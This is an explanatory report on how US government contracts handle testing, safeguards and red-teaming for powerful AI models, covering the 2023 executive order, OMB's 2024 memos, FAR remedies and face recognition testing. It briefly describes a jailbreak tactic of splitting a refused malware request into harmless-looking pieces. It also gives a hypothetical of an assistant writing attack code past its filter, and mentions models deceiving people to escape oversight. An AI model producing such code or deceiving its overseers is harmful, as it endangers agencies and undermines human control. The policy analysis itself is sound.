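# Testing, safeguard and red-teaming requirements in government contracts for powerful AI models

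## How governments buy AI models and what a testing clause does

Government agencies buy the same AI models that businesses and individuals use. Some of these models can also help with weapons, cyberattacks or surveillance, and agencies have begun to include terms about that risk in their purchase contracts. One such term is a testing clause, which may require the supplier to share test results or keep certain protections switched on, or may let the buyer run its own tests. How well the clause works depends on who signed the contract and what the buyer can do after the model does something it shouldn't.

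### Dual-use models, tests and safeguards

A foundation model is a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. The large language models behind chat assistants are the main example. In October 2023 President Biden defined a riskier subset, the "dual-use foundation model", in Executive Order 14110, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Such a model had to learn from broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means learning from raw material (by predicting the next word of a text, for instance) without people labeling it first. It had to contain at least tens of billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and to work across a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform at a high level, or be easy to modify so that it would, on tasks that pose a serious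 risk to security, to national economic security, or to public health or safety. The order gave three examples of such tasks:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, produce, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, against many kinds of target;
- slipping out of human control or oversight by deceiving people or hiding what it does.

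A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses. This makes sense for a buyer, because the capability stays in the model while a supplier can add, weaken or remove safeguards from one version to the next. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, pointed out that AI researchers use "foundation model" more loosely, with no minimum size, and that not every foundation model has dual-use capabilities.

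President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), and no single term has replaced Biden's. Trump's own Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), uses "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark of their cyber capabilities. The test does not consider weapons of mass destruction, escape from human control or model size. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the contracts through which many US agencies buy software, used "large language models" in its June 2026 draft clause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). European law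 uses "general-purpose AI model". A contract that imposes duties based on one of these categories therefore needs its own definition, especially where the official threshold is secret.

An evaluation is any planned measurement of what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, a tester might give a model 500 questions about software flaws and count the correct answers. Red-teaming is a type of evaluation in which people or programs try to make the system fail. A red-teamer might ask for a working piece of malware and, if the model refuses, ask for the same program in ten harmless-looking pieces. A safeguard is a measure that limits harmful output or use, such as a filter that checks every answer and blocks the ones containing attack code.

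The same red team can get opposite results from a bare model and from the finished product with its filters running. A contract that requires "red-teaming results" without naming the configuration lets the supplier choose it.

### The chain between developer and agency

A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic develops a model, and a cloud company hosts it or a reseller licenses it. A main contractor (US officials say "prime contractor") builds the model into a help desk or an intelligence tool, and the agency signs its contract with that company. Real supply chains are often more complicated. *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to federal agencies, lists data collectors and labelers, model developers, infrastructure providers, system integrators and AI service providers as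 participants.

A contract binds only the parties that sign it. The developer makes promises to the cloud host, the host to the main contractor, and the main contractor to the agency. The agency therefore usually has no direct contractual link, which lawyers call privity, with the developer, the one company that knows how the model was trained and which attacks have worked against it. GSA's March 2026 draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, reflects this arrangement. It defines "Contractor" as the business in direct contract with GSA, and "Service Provider" as a company that provides, operates or licenses the AI system without being a party to the contract. Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* notes that a Service Provider may not even be a subcontractor.

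Agencies usually extend a requirement to subcontractors through a flowdown, a clause that the main contractor must repeat in its own subcontracts. This works only if the main contractor has enough bargaining power to get the developer to accept the clause. A small integrator that rents a model on the developer's standard online terms is unlikely to get them changed. If the model then fails, the agency has a claim against the integrator, but the integrator can recover from the developer only what those terms allow.

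GSA negotiates some direct deals under a program called OneGov. Konkel (2026), in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*, reported one in October 2026 that offers agencies discounts on licenses and pilot projects until September 2028. A direct contract creates the missing contractual link between the government and the company, but it does not by itself add any right to test.

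### Buying on commercial terms

Federal purchases in the United States follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). Its Part 12 covers commercial products, which are roughly whatever the private market already buys. The government is rewriting the FAR, and agencies already use the new text through "deviations", formal permissions to depart from the codified regulation. The slower rulemaking is still under way, and the proposed rules gave no date for final ones, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*. The Defense Department's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12* directs its contracting officers to use the revised version from February 1, 2026.

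The revised text, which the Department of Energy's *Part 12* (2026) reproduces, pushes agencies toward ordinary market terms. An agency must buy a commercial product when one meets its needs. It must look first to existing government-wide contracts, so GSA's terms apply widely. For services, it relies on the contractor to do all the inspection and testing before delivery. It takes software under the same license as the public, and it generally must not demand technical information that the supplier does not customarily give the public. An unpublished red-teaming report looks very much like such information, though the word "generally" leaves room for argument. Agency heads may also treat a purchase as commercial because it will help defend against cyber, nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack, so some of the purchases closest to the dual-use problem can go through the lightest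 procedure.

Under the codified FAR, the government relies on the contractor's assurances that the product conforms to the contract. This is reasonable for a desk or a spreadsheet program, since thousands of other customers have already found the faults. It also lets the government buy from companies that would not rewrite their terms for one buyer. Relying on assurances is less reasonable for a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, because ordinary customers have little reason to look for ways to make it produce attack code and may not report any they find.

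Contracting officers cannot add a testing clause on their own initiative to fill the gap. Under the revised Part 12, they may include only the prescribed clauses unless the agency issues a deviation or its own supplement to the FAR directs them to include others. GSA issued a deviation for its AI clause on October 1, 2026, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*), with an effective date of October 19 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Suppliers' own terms had been contentious earlier in the year. The March draft did not mention vendors' standard commercial terms, even though GSA's main catalog of contracts is a channel for commercial products (Wiley, 2026, *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*).

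### Six things a clause can do

Suppose an agency buys a chat assistant for its cybersecurity staff, and four months later an employee gets it to write attack code that its filter should have blocked. The agency's options then depend on which of six functions its contract terms perform. Young's memo, which is no longer in force, contained examples of nearly all six.

The least demanding is a statement of fact. Young's list included the model's version, capabilities and mitigations, its intended purpose and its known limitations. She asked vendors only for the model details they had, and resellers often lack them. After the failure, the agency can compare the statement with what happened. If the statement was false when the supplier made it, the supplier has breached the contract and may face liability under the False Claims Act, the US statute on defrauding the government. If it was true,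 the agency has no claim, although the statement left it better informed.

A deliverable is something the contractor must hand over, such as a red-teaming report. The agency can withhold acceptance if the report never arrives. Once the contractor delivers it, the obligation is met whatever the report finds, unless another term attaches a consequence to the findings. In the example, the agency would have a report that is at least four months old and describes a version of the model that may no longer be running.

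An access right lets the buyer, or a laboratory acting for it, test the system itself. For AI that affected people's rights or safety, Young required contracts to give agencies enough access and time for testing in real-world conditions, and forbade terms that would stop an agency from disclosing its methods and results. She also let agencies accept regular test results from the vendor instead. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) treats the abilities to evaluate a system, interact with it and verify claims about it as separate, and lists the verification of model properties among the open problems. A buyer with only a report has to take the developer's word for how the test went. A buyer with access can reproduce the attack-code failure and document it, but still cannot make anyone repair the filter.

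If the testing clause sets a pass mark, the agency accepts the product only if it reaches that mark. The contract might require the assistant to refuse 98 percent of a set of attack requests that the supplier has never seen. If the assistant falls short, the agency rejects it and doesn't pay. The pass mark can go in a contract addendum, where the codified FAR says contracting officers are to write alternative inspection procedures for complex products or critical uses. But the mark applies only at acceptance. If an assistant passes in March and a problem appears in July, the agency must rely on its rights over accepted goods.

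Developers revise hosted models often, and an agency may not notice. A change-notice clause requires the contractor to announce changes to the model or its safeguards; Young wanted notice before a contractor integrated new AI features. In the example, the notice would tell the agency when the change happened, identify a possible cause of any problem, and give the agency a reason to test again before staff relied on the new version. Without such a clause, the standard federal terms offer little help, because they require both parties' written agreement to change the contract's terms, not to change the model.

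The sixth function is to provide a remedy, a consequence the buyer can enforce. Young suggested terms requiring vendors to correct unwanted behavior, by retraining if necessary, and to return to the previous version if a new one missed its performance standards. Where a contract has no such terms, the agency has the ordinary contract remedies.

### What the standard terms provide when a model fails

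The FAR's general clause for commercial purchases, 52.212-4, gives the government the right to inspect or test whatever the contractor offers for acceptance. If the product does not conform to the contract, the agency may demand repair, replacement or a repeat of the service at no extra cost, or a price reduction if none of these will work. If the contract never mentions resistance to misuse, the agency cannot use these remedies on the grounds that the assistant is easy to misuse.

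After acceptance, the agency must act within a reasonable time of discovering the defect and before the item's condition changes substantially, unless the defect caused the change. This wording suits physical goods such as trucks better than hosted models. A supplier could argue that a model update was a substantial change that ended the agency's right to act, and an agency without change notices would struggle to rebut this.

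An agency can terminate a contract for convenience at any time, even if the vendor is not at fault, but it must pay for the share of the work already done plus reasonable charges that result from the termination. It can terminate for cause if the vendor defaults, fails to comply with the contract, or fails to give adequate assurances of future performance when asked. The agency then owes nothing for anything it has not accepted and may be able to recover damages. The revised rules also require it to send a warning notice before terminating for cause, except for late delivery. If the agency lacked grounds, the termination counts as one for convenience and the agency pays accordingly. The clause has no paragraph on suspension, so a buyer that wants to pause the service and the payments during an investigation has to add one.

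The damages an agency can recover are limited. The contractor warrants that the product is fit for the particular purpose described in the contract, which in the example might be no more than "answering staff questions". Unless an express warranty provides otherwise, the contractor owes no consequential damages for defects in items the agency has accepted. If an intruder used the assistant's code to wreck the agency's network, rebuilding it would cost far more than the license, and that cost would probably count as consequential damages.

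Where a promise appears in the contract also affects its strength. The codified version, the FAR's *Contract Terms and Conditions* (2023), ranks addenda, including software licenses, above the paragraphs on inspection, warranty and termination, so a supplier's license can override those paragraphs where the two conflict. The revised text ranks a separately incorporated clause above the addenda. An engineer would most naturally write a safety requirement in the technical specification, which the revised text ranks last.

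### Memos, clauses and laws

A memo such as Young's instructs agencies, and a supplier has no obligation under it until a contracting officer writes the requirement into a solicitation or contract. Young told agencies to include such a requirement for any information they were obliged to obtain. If an agency ignores that instruction, it answers to the White House, but the supplier has not breached anything.

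A testing clause binds the contractor that signed it, but only under that contract and while it lasts. A developer that will not accept the clause can turn down the contract and sell the same model to other customers.

Unlike a contract, a law binds people who haven't agreed to it. Executive Order 14409 involves both voluntary arrangements and binding law. Trump directed agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to covered frontier models before releasing them to other trusted partners. Under the order, that section does not authorize compulsory licensing, and outsiders gain no rights they could enforce in court. The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecutions under existing criminal statutes, including the federal computer-crime law. Those statutes apply to anyone who uses AI to break into a computer,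 whether or not they have a government contract.

As of July 2026, no federal statute required developers to test their models before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published that month, found mandatory evaluation only in proposed legislation, such as the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025. It warned that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers chose not to take part.

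## The 2024 White House memos: red-teaming results as something the supplier must hand over

Congress had not required AI developers to test their models, but in the Advancing American AI Act it told OMB to develop an "initial means" of keeping federal contracts for AI systems in line with the office's guidance on AI. President Biden signed the Act on December 23, 2022, as part of the annual defense bill, according to AI Law Wiki's *Advancing American AI Act*. OMB's director had to consider the recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence when writing the guidance, according to the Act's text on govinfo, the government's publications site.

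Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 gave OMB 150 days to issue guidance to agencies, including recommendations on external testing, with red-teaming for generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content), and on independent checks of what vendors say about their products. OMB then had another 180 days to develop a way to align contracts with that guidance. Shalanda Young, OMB's director at the time, met both deadlines to the day, issuing memo M-24-10 on March 28, 2024, and memo M-24-18 on September 24.

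### The March memo: a recommendation

OMB published a draft of the first memo within days of the order. The law firm Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) noted that the draft raised the idea of "tailored risk management requirements" in contracts for generative AI. The final version, Young's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), encouraged agencies to include such requirements, "particularly for dual-use foundation models". It suggested "requiring adequate testing and safeguards", the results of internal or external testing, including red-teaming, labels for AI-generated content, and relevant standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

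Young introduced the whole procurement section as recommendations, so an agency could buy a dual-use model without asking for any test results and break no rule. She also did not define "adequate."

The harms she listed are also a poor match for the models she singled out. The red-teaming was to cover risks "such as discriminatory, misleading, inflammatory, unsafe, or deceptive outputs", a list that repeats the wording of Biden's order. Only "unsafe" could be read to include instructions for a weapon or a cyberattack. An agency buying a dual-use model could have followed the passage and received a thorough report on insulting and misleading answers that didn't cover pathogens.

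Two other recommendations in the March memo dealt with whether a buyer can trust a test result. Young told agencies they should regularly check contractors' claims, including by testing the product in the setting where they planned to use it. She also said they should make sure, as appropriate, that developers had not trained their models on the test questions, because a model trained on them can score well without being any better at the work.

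Between the two memos, outside groups pushed for firmer rules. On July 31, 2024, MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, called for red-teaming requirements for AI products that agencies buy (Livesay, 2024, *Federal government should require red teaming for 'high-risk' AI systems*). HackerOne, a security company, had recommended red-teaming with a transparent method and a written list of the harms an agency wants to avoid. According to HackerOne's *New Guidance for Federal AI Procurement Embraces Red Teaming*, the September memo reflected its core recommendations. The company sells red-teaming, so it had a commercial interest in the outcome.

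### Which purchases the September memo covered

The White House released the second memo on October 3, 2024, nine days after Young signed it, according to the White House's *OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government* (2024). It made the recommendation on red-teaming results a requirement, but only for what Young called "general use enterprise-wide generative AI".

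To qualify, a product had to be a foundation model or another generative system with many uses. The agency also had to want it for purposes too general to specify before the purchase, such as office productivity or application development. Finally, either staff in more than one part of the agency would use it, or the agency would buy it through a contract open to more than one part of the government.

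That last alternative was broad. Young's examples of such contracts included the Multiple Award Schedules, GSA's main catalog, so it would have covered a single office that ordered a chat assistant there. The definition also included generative AI that a vendor added to an existing contract, such as one for cloud computing. Vendors do bring AI into agencies this way. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, found in *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* (2026) that some agencies awarded new contracts to get AI, while in other cases industry introduced it.

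The definition excluded products bought for one narrow task and features that cannot give detailed answers to a wide range of open-ended requests. The memo as a whole excluded common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor that suggests text and corrects spelling. But it would probably have covered a word processor that an agency bought mainly for its AI functions.

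The definition therefore depended on how broadly an agency planned to use a product, not on whether the product had dangerous capabilities. The requirement would have covered a general chat assistant for an agency's human resources staff, but not a model its cybersecurity team bought only to find flaws in the agency's software. Yet finding and exploiting software flaws is one of the three dual-use tasks in Biden's order. In a footnote, Young strongly encouraged agencies to seek the same terms in other generative AI contracts where appropriate, but conceded that this might not always be feasible.

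She also left out much of the government's most sensitive work. The requirements did not apply to the intelligence agencies, or to AI that any agency acquired as a component of a National Security System, the term in US law for information systems involved in intelligence, military command, weapons and similar functions. The Pentagon was not exempt as an organization. The requirements could have covered a chat assistant for a military payroll office, but not a model for planning cyber operations, even though the buyer of that model would have had the most reason to ask what it could do in an attacker's hands. Young's March memo similarly excluded National Security Systems and pointed to separate policies for them.

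### What the contract had to contain

Within the covered purchases, Young used several grades of obligation, and the differences decide what an agency could leave out.

| Wording | What it applied to |
|---|---|
| Agencies **must** require the vendor to | Label realistic AI-made audio, images and video; document how it trained and evaluated the product; follow best practices to prevent harmful output; document the filters and other limits on such output; provide documentation of tests, red-teaming results and fixes |
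| Agencies **must consider** requiring the vendor to | Protect against uses of the product that break law or policy, for example through monitoring or refusal of prohibited requests |
| **Should** | The documentation has enough detail for the agency to understand the basis of the conclusions and, where appropriate and practicable, to reproduce the results; the agency chooses which risks it covers |
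| Agencies are **encouraged** to | Require coverage of nine listed risk categories |
| Agencies **may** | Accept test reports from the US AI Safety Institute as part of compliance |

The red-teaming provision, section 4(f)(v), required the vendor to document testing, both before deployment and on an ongoing basis. The vendor also had to supply red-teaming results, including those from any relevant third-party testing, and describe the steps it took to fix the problems that testers found. Where feasible, some of this documentation was to be public.

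Including third-party results was valuable to buyers because a developer may hire an outside laboratory, receive an unflattering report, and show customers only its own tests. Young's wording covered the outside report too. But the word "relevant" gave the vendor some room to leave things out, and the agency would have struggled to notice that a report was missing if it had never heard of it.

The provision was less clear on whether the vendor had to do any red-teaming. Its heading was "Conduct Evaluations, Testing, and Red-Teaming and Share Results", but the text underneath required only documentation. A vendor that had never red-teamed its product could have argued that it had no results to document. In March, Young had recommended requiring adequate testing as well as its results. An agency that wanted to require testing in September would have had to write that requirement into the contract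 itself.

Resellers had a different problem, because section 4(f)(v) did not include the allowance Young made elsewhere for vendors without details of the underlying model. A reseller would have had to get the red-teaming results from the developer, and could not safely have signed the contract if the developer refused. This put some pressure on developers that wanted federal customers, even those that never signed a federal contract themselves.

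The level of detail was only recommended, with a "should" qualified by "where appropriate" and "if practicable". This matters because reproducing a test is the main way a buyer can check a report without relying on its author. To rerun a red-teaming exercise, the agency would need the attack prompts, the model version, the settings, and the rule testers used to decide whether an answer was harmful. A vendor could reasonably object to sharing prompts that extract weapons information, and the two qualifications would have supported that objection, so full details of the results an agency would most want to check were among the easiest to withhold.

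Young set weaker requirements for safeguards than for documents. Agencies only had to consider requiring protections against illegal or prohibited use, so an agency that discussed the idea and rejected it had still complied. The duty to prevent harmful output was mandatory, but a vendor could meet it by following best practices, even if its product later produced something dangerous.

Agencies could accept reports from the US AI Safety Institute (later the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), the government's own testing body for advanced models. In August 2024 the institute announced agreements with two US AI companies that gave it access to their major new models before and after release, according to Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024). These were the first agreements of their kind, so a buyer of another company's model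 was unlikely to find an institute report to use. An institute report could only contribute to compliance, and the agency still had to require further documents as appropriate.

### The nine risk categories

Without instructions, a vendor would choose which dangers to test for. Young said agencies should decide what the documentation covered and encouraged them to include nine categories, which she took from a longer NIST list:

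- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information;
- confabulation, meaning false content that the model presents as fact;
- dangerous or violent recommendations;
- data privacy;
- "human-AI configuration", which covers problems in how people and AI systems interact, such as relying on the system too much;
- information security violations;
- violations of copyright and other intellectual property;
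- obscene, degrading or abusive content, including sexual images of children and intimate images made or shared without consent;
- toxicity, bias and homogenization, the last of which means outputs that become too much alike.

This list fits dual-use models much better than the March list. The first category matches the weapons task in Biden's definition. The cyberattack task fits best under information security, but the memo did not explain that heading. A vendor could have taken it to mean leaks of the agency's data, tested only for those, and never asked the model to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw).

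The third dual-use task, evading human control through deception, has no separate category. A footnote on human-AI configuration mentions "deceptive or obfuscating behaviors by AI systems" among several other problems. A vendor could have filled that part of its report with a study of whether office workers trust the assistant too readily. An agency that wanted results on attack code or deception needed to name them in the contract.

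Most of the other categories concern ordinary office use, which makes sense for a product that thousands of civil servants would use to draft letters and summarize documents. False or biased answers would probably cause them problems far more often than requests for instructions for making nerve agents. However, Young set no minimum amount of testing for any category, so a vendor could submit a report that covered the common problems thoroughly and the rare and severe ones in two paragraphs.

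### Stronger terms for AI that affects rights or safety

Young put her most demanding testing terms in section 4(d) of the memo, which covers AI whose use affects people's rights or safety. One example would be a system that helps decide whether to deny someone benefits or flag a transaction as fraudulent. Agencies had to make both existing and new contracts for these uses comply by December 1, 2024.

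When an agency ran its own independent evaluation, it had to use data it had defined itself. The data was supposed to resemble what the system would handle in practice and, as far as practicable, be kept from the vendor. This turned the March memo's warning about leaked test questions into something close to a rule. If an agency tests a fraud detector on 5,000 old cases the vendor has never seen, it is much harder for the detector to score well by memorizing answers.

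The right to real-world testing extended to outsiders acting for the agency, so an agency without its own specialists could have had a laboratory do the testing. If the agency relied on the vendor's results instead, they had to be detailed enough, where practicable, for someone else to verify or reproduce. The agency was also free to disclose results. This was a useful protection because some commercial software licenses ban customers from publishing test results, and one agency's findings could save others from the same bad purchase.

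The terms for dealing with a failure were weaker. Young said only that agencies should consider a right to return to an earlier version. Incident reporting was closer to a requirement. "To the greatest extent practicable", contracts had to require vendors to have a process for disclosing serious incidents within 72 hours, or in a timely manner that reflected their severity. The 72 hours began when the vendor reasonably believed that an incident had occurred.

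Each agency was to decide what counted as serious. Young's examples included loss of life, material damage to property, and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. If an employee got a model to write working attack code and nothing further happened, none of these examples would have applied. An agency that wanted to hear about such near misses had to include them in its definition.

These terms were backed by a consequence that the red-teaming provision lacked. An agency that could not carry out the required risk practices, and had no waiver, had to stop using the system for purposes that affected rights or safety. A vendor that refused testing therefore risked losing the work.

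Whether these terms applied depended on how the agency used the AI. They did not apply to a powerful model that drafted office memos, even if it could help an attacker, but they did apply to a much simpler program that screened benefit claims. If staff started using a general chat assistant to screen claims, the agency had to update the contract.

### A chat assistant for 20,000 staff

An agency might buy a chat assistant for 20,000 employees in six bureaus. The purchase would meet the definition because the assistant answers open-ended questions and staff in several bureaus would use it. The contracting officer would then have to turn section 4(f)(v) into a deliverable, and the memo leaves most of the practical choices to the agency.

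The officer might require a test report 15 working days before acceptance and another every six months. Each report would identify the model version and whether testers used the bare model or the finished assistant with its filters. For each of the nine categories, it would give the number of attacks, the number that succeeded, the fixes, and the results of a repeat test. Outside laboratories' reports would go in an annex. The officer would also ask bidders for an early copy with their proposals, because Young separately told agencies to compare the safety and security of competing products, and they need the report before the award to do that.

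The memo required the test documentation, the red-teaming results and the account of fixes. The officer would add the deadlines, the version number, the configuration description and the counts for each category to these requirements.

Suppose the first report describes 1,500 attempts to obtain attack code, of which 60 (4 percent) succeeded. The developer then improved a filter, and when testers repeated the attempts, 6 (0.4 percent) succeeded. The agency has learned that the protection can fail, what kind of attack gets through, and that the developer responded. It can restrict the assistant's access to sensitive systems and train its security staff to watch for similar requests. It can also ask a competing bidder for the same figures.

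The agency might then try to estimate its own risk. If 20 employees each made 50 attempts in a month, about four of the 1,000 attempts would succeed at a rate of 0.4 percent. But this estimate holds only if employees attack the way the testers did. The repeat test used attacks the developer already knew about when it improved the filter, so new ones might work far more often. The agency also can't tell from the report how many employees will try.

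The reported tests may cover only the developer's standard product, while the agency's version searches internal documents and follows instructions that an integrator wrote. The agency also could not tell from the report whether the developer had run other tests and left them out. If the model changed a month after delivery, the agency might not learn of it until the next report five months later, unless the contract also required notice of changes. Even with the full list of attack prompts, the agency would need permission to try them on the live product, and the memo required testing access only for uses that affect rights or safety.

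The agency might also have no power to act on poor red-teaming results, because Young did not require a pass mark. If 300 of the 1,500 attacks had succeeded, an honest report would still have satisfied section 4(f)(v).

### Eleven days in force

The terms for AI that affects rights or safety applied from December 1, 2024, but the red-teaming duty started later. It covered contracts resulting from solicitations (formal invitations to bid) issued on or after March 23, 2025, which was 180 days after the memo's date and 510 days after Biden signed his order.

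President Trump's revocation of that order did not cancel the September memo, which was also based on the 2022 Act. But on January 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14179. Its text in the Federal Register, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave OMB 60 days to revise both of Young's memos to fit the new policy. The deadline fell on March 24, one day after the red-teaming duty began. Where agencies could not immediately change earlier measures that conflicted with the new policy, they were to grant whatever exemptions they could in the meantime. A contracting officer preparing a solicitation that winter therefore had good reason to expect the red-teaming requirement to change or disappear.

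OMB missed its deadline by ten days. On April 3, Trump's new OMB director, Russell Vought, rescinded and replaced the September memo with *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025). The duty had applied to new solicitations for 11 days, from March 23 through April 2, and eight of those were working days.

Few agencies could have completed a purchase under the duty in that time. Writing a solicitation, receiving bids and choosing a winner for an agency-wide product usually takes months, so a contract that began with a solicitation in late March would normally have been signed after the memo was no longer in effect. Renewals could be faster, because the memo also applied when an agency exercised an option after March 23 to extend an existing contract. An agency whose contract for an AI assistant came up for renewal in the last week of March could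 have added the red-teaming terms within days, if the vendor agreed to them.

Any agency that had the terms in a signed contract kept them, since rescinding a memo does not amend a contract. Other agencies could still ask for the same documents, but no OMB memo required it. Vought's own rules for AI contracts applied only to solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, 180 days after his memo. Until then, for almost six months, an agency inviting bids for a general-purpose model had no OMB rules in force that were specific to buying AI.

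## Face recognition: buying on the strength of independent tests

An agency that relied on Young's red-teaming provision would have received results that the supplier had produced or collected. Buyers of face recognition software have better evidence for comparing products before they sign a contract, because government laboratories test the software on photos its developers have never seen and publish the error rates.

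### How a face match goes wrong

Face recognition software turns each face into a template, a mathematical summary of its features, and compares templates to produce a similarity score. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) distinguishes two uses. One-to-one verification compares a new photo with one known face, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. One-to-many identification searches a gallery, such as a police force's custody photos, for faces resembling the one in the new photo, which testers call the probe.

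The software scores how similar two photos are and treats them as a match if the score exceeds a threshold. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score above the threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two photos of the same person that score below it. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but makes the software miss more true matches. A bank would probably choose a high threshold, while detectives looking for a missing child might accept dozens of wrong candidates.

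A one-to-many search has many more chances to produce a false match than a one-to-one comparison. If the false match rate is *p* and the gallery holds *N* photos, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, assuming the comparisons are independent. With a false match rate of one in a million and a gallery of 180,000 photos, that chance is about 16 percent. With 19 million photos, each search would produce about 19 false matches on average.

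Testers therefore measure searches separately. The false positive identification rate, or false alert rate for short, is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that wrongly return a match. The true positive identification rate is the share of searches for people in the gallery that return the right person.

### Young's terms for biometric systems

Young's September 2024 memo included a passage on systems that identify people by their faces, irises, fingerprints or gait. Young wrote that agencies "should" make sure their contracts covered the following points, in this order:

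1. The vendor did not train the system on data collected in violation of law or federal policy, and operational tests show that it is accurate enough across different groups.
2. The vendor submits face recognition systems to NIST's evaluations, where practicable.
3. The vendor supplies documents or test results, with the underlying data where appropriate, so that someone independent can validate the system's performance.
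4. Laboratory tests of the algorithm come first, followed by continuous tests of the operational version in conditions as close as possible to real use.
5. The buyer can set a minimum similarity threshold.
6. Photos meet minimum quality standards, including those in the gallery and the training data.
7. A one-to-many search returns a list of candidates with their scores whenever possible, and the system logs its inputs, settings and results.

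These terms are far more specific than Young's red-teaming provision, largely because the field already had agreed measures and a public laboratory to apply them. They also let the buyer raise the threshold after delivery if false alerts become a problem, and let an auditor use the logs to reconstruct why the system proposed a particular person. But Young set no maximum error rate, and the phrase "sufficiently accurate" left each agency to choose its own.

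The terms applied to new solicitations for the same 11 days as the red-teaming duty. The World Privacy Forum (2024) noted that Young's March 2024 memo had already told agencies to request test results on how well a system matches identities. In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service described submission to NIST as voluntary and suggested that Congress might consider directing agencies to require it. A pending bill, the Facial Recognition Act of 2025, would require law enforcement agencies that use the technology to undergo annual NIST tests of accuracy and bias. NIST's evaluations continue after the memo's end, and agencies can still ask for any of Young's terms, but vendors can decline the tests.

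### NIST's tables and Homeland Security's test facility

NIST began testing face recognition products in 2000. In 2023 it split the program into one track for verification and identification and another for analysis of photos, such as estimating age or judging image quality. For the recognition tests, a developer submits its algorithm as software, and NIST runs it on photos it keeps private, then publishes the results for each algorithm. Every algorithm is tested on the same photos and no developer can train on them, which addresses the problem of leaked test questions that Young raised in March 2024.

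NIST reports results separately for different kinds of photo, and an algorithm's rank can vary between them. In one update, an algorithm from the French company Idemia came fourth on mugshots, border photos and kiosk photos, seventh when matching visa photos with border photos, and ninth on mugshots taken 12 years apart, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*. Idemia advertised that its algorithm was more than twice as fair as its 20 most accurate competitors. A buyer would need to check which photos and which measure of fairness such a claim refers to.

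NIST published a major study of demographic differences in 2019. Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of 'bias' in facial biometrics* reported that the study found significant differences in how accurately some algorithms matched women and people with darker skin. The Congressional Research Service cites GAO's broader summary of the program's findings, which says that the technology usually works better on lighter-skinned men than on darker-skinned women, and better on younger adults than on children or elderly people.

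A buyer may also find that NIST has never tested the product it wants. Biometric Update's *GSA biometrics evaluation raises scope and purpose questions ahead of pilot* reports that when GSA evaluated identity-checking services, only one of the possible vendors had submitted an algorithm to NIST's one-to-one test. A critic of GSA's choice argued that such vendors typically outsource the face matching. The buyer then has to find out whose algorithm the product uses, and which version, before it can use NIST's tables.

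A system that scores well on standardized photos may not do as well on poor-quality ones. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, warn that accuracy falls sharply when the photographer hasn't followed a formal standard and the subject isn't cooperating.

The Department of Homeland Security tests systems in conditions closer to actual use and compares them at its annual Biometric Technology Rally. The Congressional Research Service describes two studies at the department's test facility. In one, from 2023, researchers examined 158 systems and found that 99 percent gave higher similarity scores to lighter-skinned participants and 74 percent gave lower scores to women. These percentages are not error rates, because a lower score causes a missed match only if it falls below the threshold. They do indicate which groups would be the first to have missed matches if a buyer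 set the threshold too high.

The second study, from 2025, found a problem at an earlier stage, when the system detects faces. In certain realistic scenarios, some systems built on older, nonproprietary methods detected the faces of 99.7 percent of lighter-skinned people but only about 76 percent of darker-skinned people. A system cannot match a face it has not detected, and a buyer who looked only at matching accuracy on clear photos could miss this failure. Not every product has such gaps. ID Tech reported that the vendor Paravision achieved a 100 percent identification rate across Asian, Black and White groups and for men and women in a Homeland Security test. Buyers therefore have good reason to want results for the exact product on offer instead of an industry average.

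### Britain's test of the police database

British police started with laboratory results and then moved to operational tests, the order Young later recommended. London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police knew from NIST's work that their NEC algorithm performed well, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology*. They then had the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, test it for their own uses. NPL found no difference between demographic groups in searches of stored photos. For live cameras, it found settings at which the differences were not statistically significant.

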